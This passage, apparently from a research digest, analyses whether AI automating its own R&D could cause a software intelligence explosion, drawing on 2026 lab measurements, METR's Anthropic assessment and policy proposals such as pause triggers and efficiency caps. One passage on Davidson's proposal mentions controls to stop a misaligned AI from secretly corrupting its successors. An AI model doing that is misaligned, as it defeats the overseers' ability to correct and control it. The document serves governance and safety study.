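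|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The delay is much larger than the simple calculation's 20% because the simulation assumes that training runs are still long when full automation arrives, while the simple calculation assumes that developers have already been shortening them as progress sped up. The delay therefore depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. Forethought concludes that an SIE is unlikely to run its full course in less than ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large.

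Every path in the simulation still ends in infinity, because nothing in the model stops retraining from getting faster.

### What if the rounds can't get any shorter?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that take seconds involve only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A model that only rewrote its own scaffolding would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord expects that AI could substantially speed up the slower loops, but that each has a minimum length.

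He doesn't estimate that minimum, but there is reason to think one exists if the chips are fixed. On the same chips, halving the length of a training run without making the model worse uses up one doubling of training efficiency. Cutting a three-month run to one day would take six or seven doublings, and cutting it to one minute would take about 17. Cutting it to zero would take infinitely many, which is impossible if software efficiency has any limit.

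Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would become exponential again if each round still multiplied A by the same factor. Ord describes how an explosion might then unfold:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. Automation shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Growth slows and levels off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

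For example, suppose software doubles every round, the first round takes 13 weeks, and each later round is 10% shorter than the last. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, software would become infinitely good in week 130. If no round could take less than one week, progress would be the same until about week 121, and software would then double every week. Even a very short minimum round length therefore prevents software from becoming infinitely good, but it might have no effect until most of the acceleration has happened.

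Diminishing returns could also end the acceleration before the rounds reach their minimum length. In this example, software doubles 25 times before they do, but in Davidson and Houlden's median case, r falls below one after about 15 doublings.

### Why infinity and acceleration coincide in GovAI's model

Tadepalli says one could reasonably define an SIE as technology becoming infinite in finite time, rather than as a self-sustaining acceleration. In his model, the two definitions are equivalent. When technology is very advanced, research capacity grows approximately as a power of the technology level A, so the model behaves like dA/dt = kA^φ. The exponent φ is above one exactly when both of GovAI's conditions hold.

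The proof is valid for that model, but it assumes a power law and improvements that take effect immediately, and Ord questions both assumptions.

Tadepalli's definition of acceleration requires the growth rate to rise by at least some fixed percentage for every 1% rise in A, however advanced technology becomes. Any smooth growth that meets this requirement forever reaches infinity at a finite date. Under Ord's A log A law, the growth rate keeps rising, but the percentage it gains from each 1% rise in A shrinks towards zero, so this growth wouldn't count as an SIE. If Ord is right about generation times, no real process could satisfy Tadepalli's definition forever.

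The limits of software would eventually end the acceleration anyway, so this matters less than it sounds. Ord's argument does change how the acceleration would probably end, since progress might settle at a fast but steady rate for a while instead of accelerating until software can't improve further. Whether progress accelerates in the first place still depends on r in Forethought's model, and on efficiency and capability returns in GovAI's.

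Ord thinks that AI systems improving their successors probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him on 2 July 2026. His paper argues only that infinite growth is hard to achieve.

### What could measurements show?

Data on recent progress can't show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how growth behaves at every later level of technology. Suppose a measure of AI progress grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard model, this would suggest that the measure will reach infinity in a finite time. But if the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every t. Ord treats estimates of returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how those returns are changing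 and how far generation times can fall.

Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale usually doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment.

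However, an infinite value on some measures would be unremarkable. A model with an infinite METR time horizon would complete tasks like those in METR's tests with perfect reliability, but it might still lack creativity or need far more data than a person does to learn something new. In Tadepalli's formula, an infinite horizon would mean only that humans had no research tasks left to do.

Progress could also be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year, would create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

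## Do measurements from AI companies show that the loop is strong enough?

During 2026, several AI companies published figures on how much AI helps with their own research. A company can measure three things: the share of research work that AI does, how much faster its models improve as a result, and whether the speed-up keeps growing by itself while the stock of chips stays the same. Only a speed-up that keeps growing in this way is an SIE. AI could write most of a company's code without making its models improve any faster, or it could double the pace of progress once without causing any further acceleration.

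### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides the most direct measurement of automation. Anthropic rated its AI research on an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

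By August, Anthropic's model Claude had reached level 4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, not on timed tests. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

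The 26% figure is the nearest published equivalent to α, the share of research tasks that AI can do in Tadepalli's model. If reaching level 4 counts as being able to do a task, the share of tasks that only humans can do fell from about 99% to 74% in half a year, a rate of 44% a year. In Tadepalli's baseline, which he built from task lengths, that share falls by 92% a year from software and extra chips combined. Using Anthropic's slower rate in his formula would lower the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8, and GovAI's easier condition would not be met.

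Two readings from one company are a poor basis for a growth rate, though, especially when the first is so close to zero, because very different curves fit them. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. If the human-only share instead shrinks by a constant proportion, as in Tadepalli's model, Claude would lead only about two thirds of the work by then.

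In its *Research acceleration* report of 6 September, OpenAI measured how much its research organisation uses AI. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. When researchers are ranked by agent use, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000.

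However, running time is a poor measure of output. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort.

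In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

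But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that The News International reported in late November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true. AI's help might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, or that help might have become much more important during the autumn.

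### From busier researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold increase in code still implies more than a doubling of each researcher's total output, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old. For example, if code and all other research work contribute equally to output, and researchers do as much of the other work as before, eight times as much code would raise output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. But if agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the real increase in code is much smaller. Kwa notes that others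 at METR disagree with the argument.

Researchers' own estimates vary even more. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

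At Anthropic, staff who used the best internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before, as The Indian Express notes. The answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's speed, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

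The phrase "12 times as productive" is also somewhat ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests interpreting an earlier claim of a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having every technical employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast without any AI. According to the post, Anthropic's systems were very unlikely to have been that useful.

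In Davidson and Houlden's model, even a true 12-fold gain on this definition would make overall progress only about 2.2 times as fast. Software would improve about 3.5 times as fast, because software progress rises only with the square root of researchers' speed when computing power for experiments doesn't increase with it. They also assume that software accounts for half of overall progress and chips for the other half. A fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

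### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates below compare recent growth in capabilities with growth before October 2025. The exception is the private indicator, which Anthropic used to judge how much AI was speeding up its research.

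| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5–2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index under other analytical choices | None given | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | None given |
| Anthropic's own estimate, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times | None given |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private August risk report | 1.97 times | None given |
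| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3–3 |

METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

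The private indicator matters because Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below twofold, and it thought a larger speed-up than that was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

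It is harder to say how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, "perhaps ≈80%". At 80%, if the effects of the different causes add up, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

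Other evidence shows that capabilities can accelerate without automated research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models. Companies began releasing these models in late 2024, before AI did much of their research. A new training method like the one behind these models bends a benchmark trend upward just as a feedback loop would.

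METR's team had expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration, but changed its mind after seeing the internal data. Outsiders can't make the same assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

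### Would the speed-up continue with fixed chips?

METR compared two periods in which AI companies were adding chips. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not the growth itself. Companies also ran more agents partly because they had more chips. In an SIE, only the growth in agent use that came from better efficiency would remain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much of its growth in agent use came from each source.

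A doubled pace could also come from partial automation alone. Suppose AI can do 26% of research tasks, as at Anthropic, and AI labour is 3.1 times human labour, as at OpenAI. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for how well tasks substitute for one another, research capacity is about 1.9 times what humans could achieve alone. Doubling the AI labour would raise capacity by only about 5%, and unlimited AI labour would bring it to just 2.2 times the human level. The example combines figures from two companies and treats an hour of an agent's running time as an hour of human work, so its closeness to METR's 1.9 is probably a coincidence. But it shows that AI could nearly double research capacity while the loop remained very weak. Further growth would have to come mostly from AI taking over more tasks.

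A better test is how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would accelerate if productivity rose by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which Naam cites, is that five more points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Research productivity would therefore have to double roughly every time the horizon doubles, but a gain of 9% a point compounds to only about 54% over five points.

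The newer polls at Anthropic could point to a stronger loop. The reported productivity gain doubled, from about 6-fold with Mythos 5 to 12-fold with the best internal model in October. That would meet the 15% condition only if the newer model was no more than about five points ahead. But the reported gain would also rise if respondents exaggerated more in the second poll, and METR gives the polls little weight.

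METR also looked for constraints that might stop progress within the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in this conclusion. Its forecast covers a year in which Anthropic can buy more chips, so it doesn't address the objection that a fixed supply of chips would leave too little compute for experiments.

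OpenAI's data are weak evidence that experiment compute is already scarce. On 7 August, the company placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. This fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of ideas, though one week at one company can't show how much extra chips would have sped up progress.

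We may not get a clear measurement in time. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that it may be hard to detect an extreme intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance. Existing benchmarks are not enough to forecast automated research, and most other evidence is what companies choose to release.

### Which figures bear on GovAI's efficiency condition?

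Tadepalli's result depends mainly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, but most of the company figures measure something else.

| Evidence | What it measures | Bearing on efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 26% | Share of research that AI leads | None; it bears on capability |
| OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays | Running time of AI agents | Indirect, because it combines cheaper agents with more chips |
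| METR's 1.9 times | Pace of growth in benchmark scores | None directly; it combines efficiency, capability and computing power |
| DeepMind's steady index | Pace of growth in capabilities | None directly, for the same reason |
| Kaplan's statement | Main source of growth in capabilities | Partial, because it concerns training and gives no rate |
| Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain | Algorithmic efficiency at a fixed capability | Direct for training, indirect for running costs |

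In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

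This is modest evidence against the view that nearly all progress depends on greater scale. It also suggests that Tadepalli's estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons may be too low. A higher share would raise the capability returns, which were already comfortably high on his estimate. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model with a moderate amount of computing power after using far more on the experiments that made it possible.

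In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Tadepalli's baseline. If running costs improved that quickly and research labour grew as he assumes, the efficiency returns would be about 2.1 instead of 1.07. Replacing only his older figure for language model training, while keeping its weight of one sixth, would raise them to about 1.2. The newer estimate therefore favours an SIE, but how strongly depends on whether better training methods also make models cheaper to run.

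METR's findings could instead lower the estimated returns to research, because they affect how one counts research labour. Tadepalli's baseline has human research staff growing 2.4-fold a year. If AI also made those researchers 1.9 times as productive within a year, research labour would have grown about 4.5-fold. Efficiency would then have to improve by more than 4.5-fold a year for the returns to exceed one, so sixfold growth would be enough but 2.5-fold would not. However, Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from a period when AI contributed less to research, so combining it with a 2026 labour figure could understate the returns.

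Anthropic has data that would help answer this question. METR's staff saw the company's historical figures for inference efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and headcount, which are close to the quantities that Tadepalli divides, but Anthropic did not let them publish the estimates of algorithmic progress. Another GovAI paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour. Those figures would show whether companies are replacing people or giving them better tools, but they would not be a substitute for measuring efficiency.

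### The sceptics' estimates

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, thinks the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. If the threshold is a strength of one, his estimate implies that the loop's present strength is about 0.1 to 0.2. By comparison, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, and the smaller of Tadepalli's two ratios has a median of 0.99.

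Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but argues that even this would not lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns diminish. According to a summary by Noahpinion, the economics blog that published his argument as a guest post in September, each gain in AI capability should speed up automated research by less than the last one did, while further progress takes exponentially more computing power and money.

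He also cites the low reliability of AI in real research. Between January and July, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project needed 20 such tasks in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, an agent would complete it about 5% of the time. Real projects allow checking and repeated attempts, so this overstates the problem. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled between March and October. Still, a system that often needs a person to correct it has not automated research in the sense that Forethought assumes.

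Much of the disagreement with GovAI may come from estimating the loop's strength before AI can do most of the work. In the earlier example, where AI can do 26% of tasks, doubling AI labour adds about 5% to research capacity. With full automation, the same doubling would add 100%. The loop could therefore be even weaker today than Naam estimates and still meet both of Tadepalli's conditions later, if AI kept taking over tasks and efficiency improved fast enough. Naam's figure is a stronger objection to the claim that an SIE has already begun than to the claim that full automation would cause one.

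Patel expects full automation to make a large difference. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he argues that current AI systems already work at about ten times human speed, and that an automated researcher working nights and weekends would do about 50 times as much each week as a person. But Naam's argument about diminishing returns still applies, because doing more work doesn't guarantee that progress gets easier.

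One of Naam's reasons has become weaker since September, when he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. METR has since found one at Anthropic. One would expect to see such an acceleration early if the loop were getting stronger, though it is not an SIE because it includes the effect of growing computing power.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look instead at the cost of progress. According to Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

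Forethought and GovAI already assume that ideas get harder to find. With full automation, an SIE is still possible as long as each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. At Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r = 1.2, and assuming no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 78% more research than the one before.

If extra AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments (an elasticity below one), Garicano and Imas's conclusion would rule out an SIE under Whitfill and Wu's condition, however slowly ideas were getting harder to find. Davidson replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the dispute returns to whether smaller experiments that use less compute are good enough.

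Research spending is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Companies competing for the same chips and staff may bid up chip prices and salaries, which makes progress more expensive even if it takes no more work. But counting only research staff can make the returns look too high, as Ho and Whitfill found with OpenAI's figures.

### How forecasters reacted

Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report, as thezvi describes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also expect such a system in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon. thezvi thought some of the changes went too far and put the chance of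 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. These forecasters judged when AI will take over research, but did not measure whether the resulting loop would sustain itself with fixed chips. The AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest influence on its new dates, so its forecasts add little independent evidence.

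## What do the two organisations think should be done?

Eth and Davidson want AI companies to prepare for an SIE before anyone knows whether one is possible, because clear signs might come too late for companies to put safeguards in place. They propose that companies keep measuring their software progress and report the results to trusted outsiders. Companies would also test whether each new system could automate AI research, both before training it and before deploying it. They would commit not to exceed a set pace of AI-driven software progress, perhaps five times the recent pace, without specific precautions.

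### What would trigger a pause?

Davidson's rough research note for Forethought, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), gives more detail. Davidson considers AI very dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. A company that used to halve its training compute requirements every year would then halve them every four months, reducing them to an eighth in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from far more capable AI.

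A company would pause development at either of two earlier warning signs, unless it already had strong safeguards:

- Software progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. The company would measure progress every two months and pause if it had made three years' worth, at the 2020–2023 pace, within 18 months. If AI was very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months would be enough.
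- AI can do many research tasks by itself. The company might test each new model on ten tasks and pause if it completed at least five. This test is for cases where progress speeds up so suddenly that the first sign gives no useful warning.

The safeguards include security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, and controls that prevent a misaligned AI system from secretly corrupting its successors. An outside organisation would also have to approve any decision to advance capabilities rapidly.

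Davidson gives lower priority to a speed limit, under which a company would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster. The company could break the promise if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race this exception could make the limit useless, since every company has a reason to see its rivals as less cautious.

Anthropic may already be near these thresholds. METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Davidson and Houlden assume that chips normally account for half of all progress. If that's right and the contribution from chips hasn't sped up, software must be improving about three times as fast for the overall pace to double, which would match Davidson's danger level. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate has a wide range and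 a later baseline than 2020–2023, but a company following Davidson's proposal would still have to investigate.

Eth and Davidson also mention a different policy aim, keeping AI progress exponential instead of letting it accelerate. Tadepalli's proposal would have roughly that effect.

### How a cap on efficiency would work

Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker who wants to slow frontier AI should target efficiency before capability. An SIE requires both kinds of returns to exceed one, and efficiency returns are much closer to that threshold. If a cap held them at or below one, so that each doubling of cumulative research at most doubled efficiency, an SIE would be impossible in the model however fast capability improved. The cap would have to cut efficiency returns by about 6% from their baseline of 1.07.

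The same reasoning applies to a policymaker who only wants slower progress. The smaller of the two ratios determines the long-run acceleration, so any cut in efficiency returns reduces it. Cutting capability returns would make no long-run difference until they had fallen by 69%, from 3.45 to 1.07.

The required cut is 1 − 1/r_E, so the 6% figure depends on r_E, which nobody has measured well. The table applies this formula, assuming that research labour keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's baseline. Under that assumption, a cap at one would also limit efficiency growth to 2.4-fold a year.

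| Efficiency returns without a cap | Required cut | Yearly efficiency growth without a cap | Cost of running AI after five years, compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 6% | 2.5-fold | 1.3 times as high |
| 1.5 | 33% | 3.6-fold | 9 times as high |
| 2 | 50% | 5.6-fold | 74 times as high |

The last row is realistic because it is close to what Ho and colleagues' estimate would imply if running costs fell as quickly as training costs. However, in 44% of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency returns are already below one, so a cap would be unnecessary.

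Tadepalli's equations also show that a 6% cut is harder to make than it sounds. If a government removed 6% of the staff or chips from AI research, progress would be slower at every level of technology, but efficiency returns would still be 1.07 and progress would still accelerate. The cap has to reduce the efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research, and keep doing so as research grows. After ten doublings, for example, it would have to hold the total efficiency gain to 1,024-fold instead of about 1,660-fold.

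Progress might still be very fast even if a cap succeeds. If efficiency returns are exactly one and capability returns are higher, the growth rate settles at a constant, which could be far above today's rate. A cap might also do little at first, because extra AI labour adds little to research while people still have to do many of the tasks. A policymaker concerned about the next year or two might therefore achieve more by slowing capability, which is the opposite of Tadepalli's long-run advice.

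### Could a government enforce it?

Tadepalli doesn't explain how a regulator would impose the cap, and the first difficulty is measurement. Davidson warns that advances in algorithms and data are hard to measure and control, and the estimates Tadepalli cites for how fast efficiency is improving differ more than tenfold. A regulator would need to distinguish returns of 1.07 from returns of 1. Public prices wouldn't be enough to measure efficiency, because a company could keep its most efficient models for its own research, which is the use that matters for an SIE.

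Current ideas for checking up on AI developers mostly concern chips. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes several. Meters could record a data centre's power use to show what kind of work it was doing, or inspectors could rerun a sample of its computations. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

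Even a perfect power meter would be a poor way to enforce an efficiency cap, because a company could get twice as much research from the same chips without using more electricity. A more promising idea from the same report is a trusted AI inspector that would examine a company's confidential systems, report only whether the company had broken an agreement, and then erase its own memory. The inspector would still need a reliable way to measure efficiency.

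It would also be hard to limit efficiency without limiting capability. Tadepalli counts better performance on existing tasks as efficiency, so the cap would cover many improvements that most people would call gains in capability. In his model, efficiency and capability also both depend on a single level of technology. To cap efficiency alone, a regulator would have to weaken technology's effect on efficiency without changing its effect on capability, but a new training method may well make AI more efficient at old tasks and able to do new ones.

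Outside AI research, the main drawback of the cap would be more expensive AI. At the baseline, the increase is modest. If efficiency returns are really 2, the cost of running AI would still more than halve every year under the cap, but hospitals, schools and businesses would wait about twice as long for any given reduction. Safety researchers would also get less AI labour from their chips. A regulator could try to cap only the models that companies use for their own research, but these are often the same models that customers use, or early versions of them.

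One of Fist and colleagues' tests for any policy is that it should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible. They don't discuss an efficiency cap, but a cap that slowed the fall in AI's running costs would do badly on this test.

A cap in one country would also help its competitors. The Institute for Progress warns that rules enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. If the same gap applies to efficiency and a rival without a cap improves at the rates in the table, the rival would catch up in about ten years with efficiency returns of 1.07, two years with returns of 1.5, and 16 months with returns of 2. A rival whose progress was accelerating would catch up sooner. One country could therefore maintain a cap alone most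 easily if returns are low, which is also when the cap is least needed.

### Slowing research by moving resources

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fist and colleagues wrote their report in response. They propose that the government and companies first agree on which kinds of automated research would be too risky. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research, defences against AI misuse, or new applications of existing models. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

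Fist, Khan and colleagues are less convinced than the letter's signatories that slowing down is wise. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, they write that they aren't certain the benefits outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out not to be dangerous. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get at least $84 million a year and could place staff inside AI companies.

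Their approach avoids the main drawback of an efficiency cap because it would put more computing power into serving customers, but in Tadepalli's model it would only delay an SIE. Moving a fixed share of chips out of AI research slows progress without changing either of the two ratios. To prevent an SIE, companies would have to keep increasing the share they moved as their AI became more efficient. The same is true of another safeguard in Davidson's note, the one he is least sure about. It would have companies use at least twice as much inference compute to make AI systems safe as to make them more capable.

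### Which figures should companies publish?

All these policies require information that only AI companies have. In its November podcast, Forethought makes the case for publishing the data that would show whether an SIE is possible. Tadepalli considers better data on efficiency the most valuable step, since efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty in his result. His analysis would need these figures:

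| Figure from AI companies | What Tadepalli used instead |
|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run frontier models at a fixed level of performance, over time | Prices of open-weight models and older estimates of training efficiency |
| Total research labour, including work by AI | Growth in staff numbers |
| A list of research tasks, with the staff time each takes and how far AI has automated it | METR's time horizons and human completion times for 96 tasks |
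| How much of recent progress came from software and how much from computing power | An outside estimate that software accounts for 46% |
| How well extra work on some research tasks makes up for a shortage on others | A value from a model of the whole economy |

The figures should all cover the same period, unlike Tadepalli's data. A company could provide most of them from its records, but it would probably need experiments to estimate the last one. Even a complete set wouldn't show whether experiment compute would prevent an SIE, because his model doesn't include it.

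In their July note, two METR researchers judged that the least certain part of the feedback loop was how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They wrote that AI companies had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months but could release much more.

The companies currently decide what to release. OpenAI says it plans to remain open about its progress even if no law requires it, while protecting security and proprietary information. CSET notes that the first transparency laws for frontier AI don't focus on signs of automated research.

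The proposals differ on who should see the data. Eth and Davidson would have companies report software progress to trusted third parties. GovAI's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments set up confidential reporting of figures, including how companies divide their computing power, and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Outside auditors could see other sensitive figures.

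Fist and colleagues generally prefer publication, though they would keep some recent breakthroughs secret. Anthropic objected to releasing METR's evidence partly because it thought this could help competitors, but Fist and colleagues think leading companies in both the United States and China are already familiar with most industry-wide technical measures. Tadepalli's calculation, at least, needs only the rate at which efficiency improves, not the methods behind it. Publishing a rate would reveal less than publishing an algorithm, but rivals could still learn from it how much they had left to gain.

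The Institute for Progress report's list of information to publish covers much of what GovAI needs, including research staff, AI use, the tasks involved in AI research and the sources of recent progress. It doesn't specifically include the first figure in the table, the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance.

Fist and colleagues also don't want the law to require companies to publish such technical data. They would limit legal requirements to risk management, safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and documents describing how a company wants its models to behave. Several bills in Congress would do part of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models that companies use internally, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

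The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, comes closer to covering Forethought's warning signs. It would require a company to report when an internal model had shown, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Such a report could alert a government that automation was advancing, but the company could still keep its efficiency figures private.
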